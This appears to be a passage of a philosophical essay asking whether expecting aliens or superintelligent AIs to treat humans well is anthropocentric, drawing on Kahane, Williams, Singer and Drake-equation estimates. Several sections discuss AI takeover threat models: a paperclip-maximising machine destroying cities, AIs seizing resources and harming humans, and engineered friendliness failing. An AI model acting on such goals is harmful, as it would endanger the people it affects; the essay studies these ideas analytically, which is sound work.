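# Whether humans have a special place, and whether expecting aliens or AIs to treat us well is anthropocentric

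## The objection and the terms it uses

People have speculated for thousands of years about how beings far more capable than themselves would treat them. For most of that time those beings were gods and angels, but much of the discussion today is about extraterrestrial intelligence and superintelligence. *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, or ETI, means any technological or thinking beings that arose elsewhere in the universe, such as a civilisation with radio telescopes on a planet of another star. *Superintelligence* means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, such as a system that outdid the best physicists, generals and novelists at their own work. A program that can only beat grandmasters at chess is not a superintelligence, because it excels at just one task.

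Many people expect aliens or AIs to be kind. Some argue that a species must outgrow war to last long enough to travel between stars, and others that a wiser mind would also be morally better. Critics reply that this expectation is *anthropocentrism*, which means treating humans as the centre or measure of things, in fact or in value. A map of the heavens with the Earth in the middle is anthropocentric about fact. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in a passage reprinted in Humanize (2022), gives an example of treating humans as the measure. He says people use human agency as the standard for every other kind, and so may miss forms of self-determination that animals have and humans lack.

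*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press' blog, applies the charge of anthropocentrism to expectations about machines. It contrasts two views of reason. On the view it credits to David Hume, learning more about the world helps an agent get what it wants but gives it no reason to want something else. On the view it credits to Immanuel Kant, some things are worth wanting, and rational beings will end up wanting them. The essay argues against concluding that clever machines are dangerous, and engineers need to take care, only if Hume is right. Even if Kant is right and clever machines find the correct values, it calls the assumption that those values will be friendly to humans "illicitly anthropocentric", because nothing guarantees that they are about us. A machine that engineers had designed to be friendly might one day conclude that humans do not matter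 and put them aside for some higher purpose.

Put as an argument, the objection runs:

1. Humans hold no special place.
2. It is reasonable to expect a far more powerful mind to treat humans well only if humans hold a special place.
3. So it is not reasonable to expect a far more powerful mind to treat humans well.

(3) follows from (1) and (2), so the dispute is about whether those two premises are true, and much of it depends on what "special place" means. Anyone who accepts (3) gives up the expectation of kindness, but does not yet have a reason to expect cruelty.

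### Three meanings of "special place"

A special place can mean a central location, and astronomers generally deny that humans have one. Their working assumption, the *Copernican principle*, is that our location in the universe is not privileged, so observers in a distant galaxy would see, on the largest scales, much what we see. The *principle of mediocrity* is the broader inference that, absent other information, we are typical members of our class. For example, someone who catches a single fish in an unfamiliar lake might guess that it is about the usual size for that lake.

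A special place can also mean greater moral importance. A being has *moral status* if its interests count morally for their own sake. Kicking a dog, for example, is wrong because it harms the dog, even if no owner minds. *Human exceptionalism* is the view that humans differ from all other beings in a way that gives them a higher standing. Nautilus, a science magazine, described studies in which researchers asked Americans whether they would save one human or several animals. Adults overwhelmingly chose the human, even over 100 dogs or pigs, while children often chose the animals.

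Exceptionalism is easy to confuse with *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Critics call speciesism a prejudice. Someone who saves the human because a human has more plans and relationships to lose is an exceptionalist. They may be wrong about the facts, but their reason could in principle apply to a Martian too. A speciesist would rank a Martian with the same plans and relationships below a human simply because it is a Martian. In practice people shift between the two views. Noema's *Giving Up On Humanity And Finding Ourselves* describes the usual question about what makes humans great as circular, because whoever asks it has already assumed that humans are superior.

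Finally, humans could be important to one particular mind. A child can be special to its mother without her believing that it outranks other children. In a story from the same Noema essay, aliens land on Earth, ignore the waiting crowd, and go to a lake to meet the axolotls, a species of salamander. The axolotls are special to these aliens, but it does not follow that they matter more than people or that their location is special.

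These meanings are distinct, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) argues that if pain is bad because of how it feels, it is just as bad at the edge of the universe as at its centre. He also distinguishes what is important *for* someone from what deserves attention from an impartial standpoint. So astronomical discoveries can support premise 1 if it is about location, but they leave it open if it is about moral importance. On moral importance, Kahane thinks that most people and most philosophical traditions credit human intelligence with a distinctive value among living things on Earth, though a minority disagree.

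The philosopher Tim Mulgan defends a much stronger version of the premise in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?* He argues that the universe has a purpose and a source of objective value, and that humans are an accident irrelevant to both. He accepts part of each side's case in the debate about God. Arguments from the existence and order of the world show at most that some God exists, not that this God is kind, and arguments from suffering count only against a kind God. Both sets of arguments are therefore compatible with a God who is interested in something other than humans. Mulgan admits that he has yet to convert anyone, and he thinks there are several reasonable ways to interpret the universe, including theism and atheism. His view is a possibility the optimist has to consider, but it does not show that humans do not matter.

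### Why the second premise carries the weight

Even if premise 1 is true in all three meanings, the objection still needs premise 2, which is hard to defend in any of them.

Expecting aliens or AIs to treat humans well does not require thinking that humans have a special location, since nobody's kindness depends on whether the recipient lives near the middle of the universe. Nor does it require thinking that humans have special moral importance, though that is easier to assume. Someone who rescues a drowning beetle need not think that beetles rank above other creatures, or even that they rank high. A powerful mind could treat humans well while ranking them level with cows, provided it also treated cows well.

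Moral importance would not guarantee humans good treatment either. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. For example, a realist may hold that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. The *orthogonality thesis* is the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except to make as many paperclips as possible. Both views could be true, in which case humans might matter more morally than anything else in the universe, and the machine would still melt down their cities to make paperclips.

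Premise 2 comes nearest to the truth if "special place" means importance to the mind in question, because a mind that sets out to treat humans well must give them some weight. But that weight need not be special, since the mind may give the same weight to everything that can suffer. Humans might also fare well under a mind that gave them no thought. *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent* starts from the Copernican principle and argues that humanity would be better off with an ETI that failed to see humans as intelligent than with one that recognized their intelligence. The argument concerns a hypothetical scenario, and we have no alien to test it on, but it is enough to show that a mind could overlook humans without harming them.

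Premise 2 therefore amounts to the claim that every good reason to expect decent treatment depends on humans being special, so one exception would disprove it.

### Grounds for expecting good treatment

A mind might treat humans well on at least four grounds. The first is impartial concern for all beings with interests, which would benefit humans along with the rest. *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* proposes looking for an AI value of this kind, concern for "all sentient beings", and compares the usual focus on human goals to astronomy that uses Earth-centred coordinates. *Epistle to the Successor (2025)*, a letter asking future AIs to be "nice" to life on Earth, partly aims to find arguments for niceness that would not depend on what the reader is made of. But impartial concern could also count against humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel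 and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) points out that if insects are sentient, there may be so many of them that their combined interests outweigh ours.

A much smaller concern might be enough. *Pseudokindness* means giving some weight, perhaps a tiny one, to what existing weaker agents want. The idea comes from an exchange between two AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano argued that even a tiny amount of it could lead an AI to spare humans, and Nate Soares doubted that an AI would have it. A builder who carries a hedgehog to the next field before digging, but would never cancel the building, shows about this much regard for the hedgehog. This is appealing because a mind with vast resources could satisfy a tiny preference using almost none of them. Humans would qualify by existing, being weak and wanting things, none of which makes them unusual. But a mind might not have even that much regard.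 *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* imagines an AI that fills the universe with endlessly varied puppet shows and no audience, and describes the futures that humans want as "a very narrow and low-dimensional band" among those that minds can want.

Norms or self-interest could also lead the powerful to protect the weak without any affection for them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Nick Bostrom (2024) uses the term *cosmic host* for the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the scale of the cosmos, perhaps very old civilisations, the operators of a simulation, or a god. He suggests that such beings may have norms, as nations and social clubs do, and that any superintelligence humans build would have prudential as well as moral reasons to follow them. *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* gives an argument from self-interest. An AI in a fast-changing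 community has to worry that a rule excluding some sentient beings today may later be changed to exclude it too, so its safest policy is to support a rule that protects all sentient beings. This argument works only if the AIs are sentient and keep enough influence to defend the rule, and the post concedes that nobody can assume they will be sentient. Bostrom's argument is limited because nobody knows what the host's norms are. He uses the idea to urge humility on humans, and suggests that the host might object to an exclusive focus on our own species' welfare.

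The last candidate is design. People who build an AI can try to make it look after them, as trainers teach a guide dog to look after its owner. This favours humans, and a critic may call that partiality, but a guide dog is useful whatever its owner's rank in the universe. Design is no help with aliens, because nobody built them for our benefit. With AI, it may fail. Oxford University Press's essay argues that a reliably friendly machine would have to understand from the inside what it is to have goals and to suffer; that understanding would make it a rational agent, and if Kant is right, rational agents might converge on values with no room for us. In *Ant aligned humans*, Vincent Conitzer raises the more practical problem that even an AI that wanted to follow instructions would have options humans could not have imagined, and human concepts would fit those options badly.

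All of these differ from the claim that a superior mind will spare humans because they are uniquely valuable or uniquely interesting. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, for example, predicts that a superintelligence will preserve humanity out of "objective recognition of value", because humans are the unique means by which the universe evolves consciousness. The objection applies here, because the reason for preserving humans is gone if they are typical of thinking beings or if the machine can produce consciousness with fewer resources by other means. The claim that humans will be spared because they are uniquely interesting is weaker still, since collectors preserve many things that they do not treat well.

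### Debunking a belief and refuting it

Some critics don't address the premises and instead argue that people expect kindness from aliens or machines because the idea flatters them. Mulgan comes close to this when he advises special wariness of "self-aggrandizing leaps", meaning comforting conclusions that we matter or that nothing does. This is sensible advice about which conclusions to examine more closely, but it doesn't disprove them.

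Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, considers the suggestion that Karl Marx arrived at his theory of alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, it would be absurd to reject the theory for that reason. Doing so would commit the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. But if someone settled what to believe by flipping a coin, the origin of the belief would matter, because a coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane concludes that a debunking argument needs two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why the person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. Together they imply that the belief is unjustified.

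The causal premise requires that the belief rest entirely on the off-track process. Vanity may have drawn someone to the question of whether aliens would be kind, but if that person has since found good reasons for the answer, the belief rests on those reasons. A critic who says "you only think that because it suits you" has therefore asserted the causal premise, but still has to show that the believer has no other grounds.

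Even a successful debunking argument would show only that a person's belief in kindly aliens is unjustified. The belief could still be true, and refuting it would take evidence about how powerful minds behave. Kahane adds that a belief's origin matters most when people have run out of reasons and are relying on intuition alone, as they often are with basic moral convictions. Beliefs about how an alien or an AI will behave are predictions, which can draw on evidence. The better that evidence, the less it matters what first made the prediction attractive.

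### The mirror charge

Kahane also notes that debunking can work against both sides of a dispute. People who expect a superior mind to conquer or hate us may be projecting too. This would be *anthropomorphism*, which means ascribing human motives or feelings to something that may not have them, as when a driver says that the car is sulking. Humans have often invaded weaker peoples, and an alien fleet that plunders the Earth looks much like our own empires.

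Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has made this charge about machines. In a statement quoted in Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he says that evolution gave humans the desire to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into AI. Yampolskiy replies that research suggests such drives arise for game-theoretic and economic reasons. An agent with almost any goal does better with more resources and without interference, even if it has no appetite for power. If Yampolskiy is right, the charge counts against predictions that AI will be hateful, cruel or eager for glory, but has much less force against the prediction that it will take what it needs and harm humans in the process. On LeCun's view, though, engineers skilled enough to build such an effective machine would have to be remarkably careless to leave out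 the safeguards.

The charge of projection is also weaker for some minds than for others. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, so a human habit in such a model, good or bad, would be no great surprise. An alien with a separate evolutionary history offers no such reason to expect a resemblance. Optimists and pessimists alike therefore owe an account of the particular mind they have in view, and three questions bring it out:

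1. What does the expectation of good treatment rest on?
2. Does that ground need humans to be special?
3. What does the evidence or argument actually support?

A beetle in a swimming pool, if it could form expectations, might hope that a passing swimmer would rescue it. This hope would rest on the swimmer's casual kindness, which does not require beetles to be special. The evidence for it would be poor, because many swimmers leave the beetle where it is.

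## What astronomy shows about human importance

People who argue that humans hold no special place often tell a story about the astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus. In this story, people until the sixteenth century thought they lived at the centre of the universe and concluded that they were its most important inhabitants, and Copernicus undermined that conclusion by showing that the Earth was not in the middle. Sigmund Freud described this as an outrage against our "naive self-love", and the astronomer Carl Sagan listed it as the first of several "Great Demotions". The story assumes that if we are not at the centre, we do not matter specially, an inference that most people who believed in a central Earth would have found odd.

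### The centre as a low place

In the astronomy that Copernicus inherited from Aristotle and Ptolemy, the Earth stood still in the middle while the Sun, Moon and planets circled it. His book of 1543 put the Sun in the middle and made the Earth one planet among several. Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, points out that much of the early resistance came from astronomers and physicists, who had good reasons. Aristotle had explained falling stones by saying that heavy matter moves towards the centre of the universe. If the Earth was somewhere else, nobody could explain why stones still fell to the ground. The new system also predicted the planets' positions no better than the old one.

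Aristotle's physics also made the centre a lowly place. The Earth lay there because it consisted of the heaviest element, and medieval writers thought that everything became finer and brighter with distance from it. Dennis Danielson's *The great Copernican cliché* (2001) collects examples of this view. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote that things grow darker and more inert towards the centre, and he warned readers not to think that the angels existed for their sake. Dante put hell inside the Earth and Satan at its exact midpoint, frozen in ice. As late as 1568, Montaigne placed humanity in "the dirt and filth of the world". Copernicus's followers, by contrast, thought they were improving our position. Galileo denied that the Earth was the universe's sump and said he wanted to ennoble it by placing it in the heavens. Kepler thought that a moving Earth gave humans the best view of the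 planets. He pitied the inhabitants of Jupiter and supposed that they had extra moons as a consolation.

Danielson's evidence comes from learned writers, so it doesn't show what uneducated people thought. He also notes an exception, the theologian Saadia Gaon, who did link a central Earth with human importance. Not everyone accepts the revised history. Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, complained that Singham had left out facts that support the popular account. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Singham quotes, thought the old cosmos gave humans an "intermediate but focal position between the devils and the angels".

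Medieval Christians could think themselves important, and Kuhn's list of the problems that Copernicus caused them shows where much of that importance came from. If the Earth was a planet, other planets might have people on them, and those people could not be descendants of Adam or know of the Saviour. That possibility threatened these believers more than the Earth's move from the centre of the universe did.

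Danielson finds the demotion story only in writing from about the 1650s onward. He does not know for certain how it arose, but he suspects that Copernicus's description of the Sun on a "royal throne" led later readers to assume the centre had always been a place of honour.

### What a typical location can tell us

Modern astronomers can reason from the assumption that our place in the universe is typical rather than special. The Copernican principle and the principle of mediocrity are rules for inferring what we can't see from what we can, and they have a good record with physical objects. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, notes that the Earth, the Solar System and the Galaxy all look fairly typical, so bodies like them should be common. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, separates this narrow use of the rule from a broader one,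 which says that we are also close to typical as observers, including in our place in time and in the chemistry and biology around us.

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* (2016) uses the broader rule to conclude that the natural processes that produced life here should be extraordinarily common and should have produced it all over the galaxy. The Fermi paradox is the question of why, if that is true, we have seen no sign of anyone else.

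The weak point is how we got our sample. A single catch is a poor guide to the size of a lake's fish if the net lets the small ones through. Similarly, observers can find themselves only where observers can exist, so our own planet had to be one on which intelligence arose. We would see such a planet whether intelligent life arises on one planet in ten or one in 10<sup>30</sup>, as long as the universe is big enough for it to happen at all, so our existence doesn't tell us which is true. Lacki calls this the weak anthropic principle, after the physicist Brandon Carter's work on it. Ćirković adds that "typical" should not mean "random", because a random location would almost certainly be in the empty space between galaxies.

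The physicist Berndt Müller argues in *The Anthropic Principle Revisited* that the Earth need not look like the average inhabited planet just because modern cosmology treats all places as equivalent on very large scales. Astronomers rejected the idea of a central Earth because of observations, he says, but nobody has yet observed a second inhabited planet. He also argues that if intelligent life is very improbable at any one star, we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with an enormous number of stars, since otherwise we would probably not be here. Astronomers whose view was always blocked by dust could have guessed this without seeing any galaxies. On this view, the vastness that makes people feel ordinary is what we would expect if beings like us were very rare.

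The rule also leads to different conclusions depending on which fact about ourselves we treat as typical. Life appeared early in the Earth's history, so some researchers infer that it starts easily and is common. Intelligence appeared late, after a time close to the Earth's whole habitable lifespan. Carter thought this would be a strange coincidence unless intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, in which case it is very rare. Lacki also reports objections to Carter's argument, such as the possibility that gamma-ray bursts and similar disasters delayed evolution.

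The broad rule, applied without such caution, also conflicts with what we see. Ćirković cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in our galaxy is nearly two billion years older than Earth. If our history were typical, millions of those planets should by now have civilisations more than a billion years old, but astronomers have found none. He concludes that something in this reasoning must be wrong, though it may be an assumption other than the rule, such as the idea that conditions in the galaxy have always been much as they are now.

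Even if the Earth is a completely ordinary planet, what lives on it could be unusually important. Similarly, an ordinary house on an ordinary street may be the only one with people in it, and if the street is on fire, firefighters should go there first. We can't judge how much anything on a planet matters from the planet's mass, orbit and chemistry without a view about what importance depends on.

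### Kahane's case for human significance

Kahane first distinguishes value from significance. A thing has value if it is good or bad at all. It is significant if it has enough value, compared with whatever else is in view, to deserve attention. A stain on your suit is bad, but it would be wrong to dwell on it while watching a terrible accident. The stain is as bad as it was before, but it deserves less attention next to the accident. Cosmic significance is the attention a thing deserves when we take everything into account.

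He then asks which facts about the universe could reduce our importance. Size can't, he argues, quoting Bertrand Russell's remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus. Duration can't either, because the good in a life does not vanish when the life ends, and the same is true of a species. The remaining possibility is competition. Perhaps we matter a little, but so much else in the universe also matters that our share of attention is close to zero.

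Kahane's answer is that the universe holds almost nothing else of the relevant kind. If you are in agony among rows of fellow sufferers, your pain is one of many. If you are the only sufferer, it makes no difference whether you cry out in a cupboard or a vast empty hall. Exploding gas giants do not compete for attention, since in themselves they are neither good nor bad. So he reaches a conditional conclusion:

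1. Humans and other sentient beings on Earth have value.
2. If there is no life elsewhere, nothing else in the universe has value, or none that compares.
3. So if there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth is the only thing that matters much, even from the widest point of view.

To move from the importance of life on Earth to the importance of humans, he needs the further premise that human intelligence has a distinctive value. He adds that people who reject this premise should still consider humans important, because humans can wreck or protect all other life on Earth.

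Someone might deny (2) by saying that beautiful objects have value even if nobody sees them. If the Grand Canyon does, then so do perhaps trillions of canyons on other planets, and their combined value might far exceed ours. Kahane replies that a God choosing between a barren universe full of splendid canyons and a dull one containing sentient life should obviously choose the second. His reply relies on an intuition, but one that very few people would give up.

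Kahane also argues that rarity adds to our value, just as the remains of an ancient statue are more precious if no others like it survive. This argument seems weaker. Rarity can make a good thing more precious, but it doesn't make a unique disease valuable, and a rare statue is precious partly because people want it. His conclusion doesn't depend on this point, because being the only thing of value is enough to support it.

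Kahane assumes that if there is life elsewhere, there is probably a lot of it. We would then be a few among many, and our extinction would matter much less. So for Kahane, human significance depends on whether there is life elsewhere, which he says we do not yet know.

### Williams's denial of a cosmic point of view

Bernard Williams, a moral philosopher who defended people's preference for their own species, thought it was a mistake to ask whether humans are cosmically significant. In a passage Kahane quotes, he distinguished failing a test of cosmic significance from there being no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, we cannot look small from it. He thought our lives can have or lack significance only from our own point of view. He regarded the idea of absolute importance as a leftover from religion, since a God who cared about us would have made us important without qualification.

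Kahane replies that Williams has confused the scope of a judgement with its source. The cosmic standpoint is a way of considering everything at once, not the opinion of some enormous observer, and people can take it even if all value comes from human attitudes. Someone who thinks badness depends on human attitudes can still say that the agony of a dying prehistoric mammal was bad, although no human was there, just as someone who thinks mathematics is a human invention can still calculate the age of the universe.

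This seems right as far as it goes, but part of Williams's position survives. If value does come from our attitudes, then a judgement about the whole universe is still *our* judgement. An alien with different attitudes could rank the same stars, planets and people differently without making any mistake. It would be mistaken only if some form of moral realism were true. Williams's view doesn't help critics of human pretensions either, because if there is no cosmic point of view, the claim that humans are insignificant to the universe is as empty as the claim that they are all-important to it.

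### Estimates of whether humans are alone

Kahane wrote that we cannot yet tell whether we are alone. Several authors have since tried to estimate the probability that we are, usually starting from the Drake equation, which gives the expected number of civilisations in our galaxy that are sending out signals now. It multiplies the rate at which stars form in the galaxy by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology arise, and the number of years a civilisation sends out signals.

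Estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy often use a single best guess for each factor, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this creates the paradox. If there is a 50% chance that the galaxy has a thousand civilisations and a 50% chance that it has none, the average is 500, which makes it look astonishing that we have detected nobody, even though the galaxy is as likely as not to be empty. They instead gave each factor a range of values. For example, the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence ranged from one in a thousand to all of them, and the time a civilisation spends sending signals ranged from a hundred years to ten billion. A computer repeatedly drew a value from each range and multiplied the values together. Humans were alone in the galaxy in 52% of cases and alone in the observable universe in 38%. Accounting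 for our failure to detect anyone raises these figures, by an amount that depends on how strong one thinks that evidence is.

The range for how often life begins is so wide that it dominates the result. The 38% therefore mostly reflects how little we know about the origin of life.

The observable universe has about 10<sup>21</sup> rocky planets, so we should expect other intelligent life in it if the chance of intelligence arising on each planet is better than about one in 10<sup>21</sup>. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that the chance could as easily be one in 10<sup>50</sup> or 10<sup>100</sup> as one in 10<sup>5</sup>, so only a small part of the range would make other intelligent life likely. Lacki objects that this argument has no natural stopping point, and that if the exponent can be as large as physics allows, no discovery could ever persuade us that aliens exist. He spread his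 uncertainty over how many conditions intelligence requires, and used the number of possible genome sequences to set a minimum probability. This gave an 18% chance that there are aliens in the observable universe, or between 1.4% and 47% on other assumptions.

Baak and Snoek (2026) give the most direct reply in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*. They say that these calculations leave out the one civilisation we know about, our own. If a coin lands heads twenty times, we conclude that it is probably unfair, even though the tosses have already happened, because a fair coin was very unlikely to give that result. In the same way, they say, our existence is evidence against a model that made any civilisation almost impossible. They reran Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model and excluded every result that predicted fewer than about 0.05 civilisations in the observable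 universe. This lowered the estimated chance that we are alone there from 26% to 2.4%.

| Estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, before counting the silence | 52% | 38% |
| Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, after counting it | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |
| Lacki | – | 82% (range 53–98.6%) |
| Baak and Snoek, rerun of the 2018 model | 48% | 26% |
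| Baak and Snoek, counting humanity as evidence | 32% | 2.4% |

The reply depends on rejecting Carter's point about selection. Nobody could have observed the Earth staying lifeless, whereas we could have seen the coin land tails. The observable universe is also, by definition, the region around whoever is observing, so it always contains at least one civilisation. If the whole universe is large enough, even a model that makes intelligence extremely rare predicts that a civilisation will exist somewhere and wonder whether it is alone. Baak and Snoek follow the physicist Daniel Whitmire in thinking that this doesn't matter, and they may be right. But anyone who still accepts Carter's argument has no reason to accept the 2.4%. Baak and Snoek also say that a single example can support only limited conclusions, and on their own figures we could easily be alone in the galaxy.

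We have not detected radio signals from any other civilisation so far, but this is weak evidence that we are alone. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) explains how detecting nothing can rule out some combinations of values in the Drake equation. How many it rules out depends on how likely we were to hear something. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) suggest that this was not very likely. In their model, life on each planet moves at random between stages, from none to primitive to intelligent to able to communicate between stars. We hear from a planet only if its signals arrive during the 65 years or so in which we have been able to receive them. Spahn and Teufl also assume that we can detect signals only from within a limited distance, and consider hundreds of light years a generous figure. By their estimate of the local density of stars, about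 two million stars lie within 500 light years of us, out of at least a hundred billion in the galaxy. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance that we would have heard from anyone by now was under 42%, and under 6% if planets typically take as long as ours did to produce a civilisation with radio.

"Alone" also has a narrower meaning in these estimates than in Kahane's argument. The Drake equation leaves out civilisations that died a billion years ago, and planets full of animals that suffer but never build a transmitter. Kahane counts both. He also considers the whole universe, while most of these estimates cover only the observable part. If the universe is infinite and intelligence has some fixed chance of arising independently at each suitable place, then it has almost certainly arisen elsewhere, however small the chance. All of this makes it less likely that we are alone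 in the sense that would give us immense significance.

### What follows for the argument

Whether humans are especially important therefore depends on what has value and on whether anyone else exists in the universe, which is unknown. Someone who hopes for kind aliens or AIs might find this encouraging, since humans may turn out to be the most important things in the universe.

Kahane argues that humans have cosmic importance only if no other life has comparable value. If he is right, the existence of aliens able to value us would take away most of that importance, which undermines the hope that they would treat us well because of it.

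An AI differs from aliens because humans could build one in a universe with no other life. But if humans are significant, it follows only that they deserve attention, not that they will get it. A Rembrandt in a dead man's attic deserves great care but may still be thrown away. Similarly, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips could accept every step of Kahane's argument for human significance and keep making them.

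Even a machine that cared about what matters from the widest point of view might not care about humans in particular. Kahane says it is good that beings like us exist, but not especially important that they be human. He thinks we would be hard to replace in practice because minds may be so rare, but a machine that could make new minds might be able to replace us.

Kahane concludes that humans do not take their continued existence seriously enough, even though, for all they know, they may be the most important thing in the cosmos. They also have strong selfish reasons to protect themselves. If the thought of their cosmic importance moves humans so little, it is a poor reason to expect aliens or AIs to care more.

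## Bernard Williams's alien rulers and the charge of prejudice

Although Williams denied that there is a cosmic point of view, he thought people are right to care more about human beings than about other creatures. In *The Human Prejudice* (2008), a lecture published after his death, he explained how both could be true, and then imagined wise and kindly aliens coming to rule us.

### Importance to us

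Humans are important, at least from our own point of view. Williams thought this unsurprising, since the people who ask how much humans matter, and the people they hope to convince, are all human. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first finding out how clever or self-aware they are. Williams argued that we need only believe humans are more important *to us*, as a child is to its mother, and not, as a critic might suspect, secretly believe that they are the most important beings in the universe.

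Another critic might accept this but ask for a further reason to favour humans. Without one, the critic says, favouring them is speciesism, a prejudice like racism. "Because she's human" sounds to this critic like "because he's white", which is no reason to give someone a job. Williams mainly had in mind the philosopher Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* is the usual starting point for the debate.

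Williams answered that preferring humans works differently from preferring one's own race. Few racists have thought that a person's race was reason enough to treat him badly. They either discriminated without justifying it or, when challenged, claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were false, and people believed them because they helped keep the system in place, but intelligence is at least relevant to whether someone should get a job. In contrast, people openly treat "It's a human being" as a reason by itself, for example when they defend human rights, and they rarely support it with facts about human abilities.

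Williams doubted that human achievements could justify our preference for humans. Our languages, literatures and technologies are far beyond those of any other animal, but it is hard to see why that should settle whether we may eat pigs. We would have to add that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for pigs to. The same goes for killing insects, whose variety Williams found wonderful, with insecticides. He thought that calling one kind of creature "simply better" than another brings back the cosmic point of view. We can say that *we* value culture more, but that just expresses again the preference the critic asked us to justify.

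Singer's alternative is to look at each individual's characteristics instead of its species. He thinks it is worse to kill a being that is aware of itself as existing over time, so an embryo, which lacks this awareness, does not have a person's right to life. Williams asked why self-awareness should matter morally if being human does not, since we value both. Singer answers that persons can suffer in special ways. He is a utilitarian, meaning he judges actions by how much good and harm they do to everyone they affect. Williams therefore turned to how utilitarians explain our concern with suffering itself.

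### The ideal observer

Many utilitarians explain impartial concern by imagining an ideal observer, whom one philosopher described as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the version Williams discussed, the observer wants there to be as little suffering as possible, whoever suffers. Ordinary compassion is weaker towards strangers, foreigners and other species. Asking what the observer would want is supposed to correct for this.

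Williams raised two problems. One is that animals cause a lot of each other's suffering, so the observer would presumably want us to stop lions from eating zebras. Utilitarians reply that we have better uses for our time, but Williams thought this a feeble excuse. He thought the real reason we don't police nature is that the idea is crazy.

He also asked what it would be like to feel every creature's suffering as vividly as one's own. He called this "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and thought that anyone who felt it and acted on it would annihilate the planet. So he regarded our inability to care equally about everything as a condition of staying sane, not a prejudice. People who want to treat animals better can still appeal to a concern that humans already have, since, as he pointed out, the dictionary definition of "humane" includes compassion towards animals.

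### The arrival of the aliens

On Earth, the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask for justifications or understand them. Williams imagined alien visitors who could do both. Some cases would be easy. If the aliens wanted to eat us, he thought it would be crazy to debate whether they had the right, and we would defend ourselves as we would against a tiger. It would also be fairly easy if they came to help in ways we could recognise as help.

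It would be harder if the aliens were benevolent and wanted to live very close to us, but were so disgusting that we could never get used to them. An even harder case is one where they look quite pleasant, are reasonable, and are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from long experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

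Williams expected humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would organise under a slogan like "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists appeal to Basque identity. He described the idea behind the slogan as loyalty to, or identity with, one's species. His main point was that we already use this idea whenever we help someone because they are human. We don't usually spell it out, because no other creature we know can be moved by loyalty to its own species in the same way.

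The collaborators might appeal to principles that any rational being could accept. Williams noted that these principles might not tell humans and aliens how to live together, so the best they could do might be a non-aggression pact. If they had to live together anyway, the shared principles might not protect what is peculiar to humans.

Williams then imagined that the aliens, knowing our history, might conclude that things would never improve in this part of the universe until they removed us. The collaborators might agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure that their hesitation was not another self-serving prejudice. At that point, Williams wrote, only one question seems to be left: "Which side are you on?"

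The aliens in this story are benevolent, fair-minded and better informed than we are. They have the virtues that optimists expect of an advanced mind, yet they may still decide to get rid of us. Williams did not claim that such aliens would think this way, and the story is not evidence of how likely that is. But when someone predicts that a wiser mind will treat us well, we should ask whether "well" means by our standards or by its own.

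### Singer's principle and his answer

Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, sets out the argument behind Singer's comparison with racism. It rests on the principle of equal consideration of interests, which is that like interests should be given equal weight. If a woman and a dog are both starving, and suffer equally, their interests in relief count equally, even though they need different food. Racism is wrong because it gives less weight to some people's interests than to the like interests of others. Speciesism does the same to animals, so Singer thinks it is wrong for the same reason.

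The philosopher Shelly Kagan has questioned this. He argues that racists rely on false factual claims, but a speciesist might simply find it intuitive that it matters whether a pain belongs to a human. Singer can't dismiss this for resting on intuition, since he also relies on intuition when he treats the capacity to feel as morally significant. Hopster replies that Singer's principle expresses fairness and non-discrimination, which most people value, while the speciesist's principle expresses favouritism, which they usually don't. He adds that a racist could similarly say that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man.

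Hopster's reply works well against the claim that human pain counts for more. But Williams claimed that humans have a loyalty to one another. People do not always disapprove of loyalty, and we would think badly of a father who paid no more attention to his own daughter than to a stranger's.

Singer replied to Williams's closing question in 2009. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the case, he said, we should overcome our tribal instinct and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

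### Savulescu's complaints and Grau's replies

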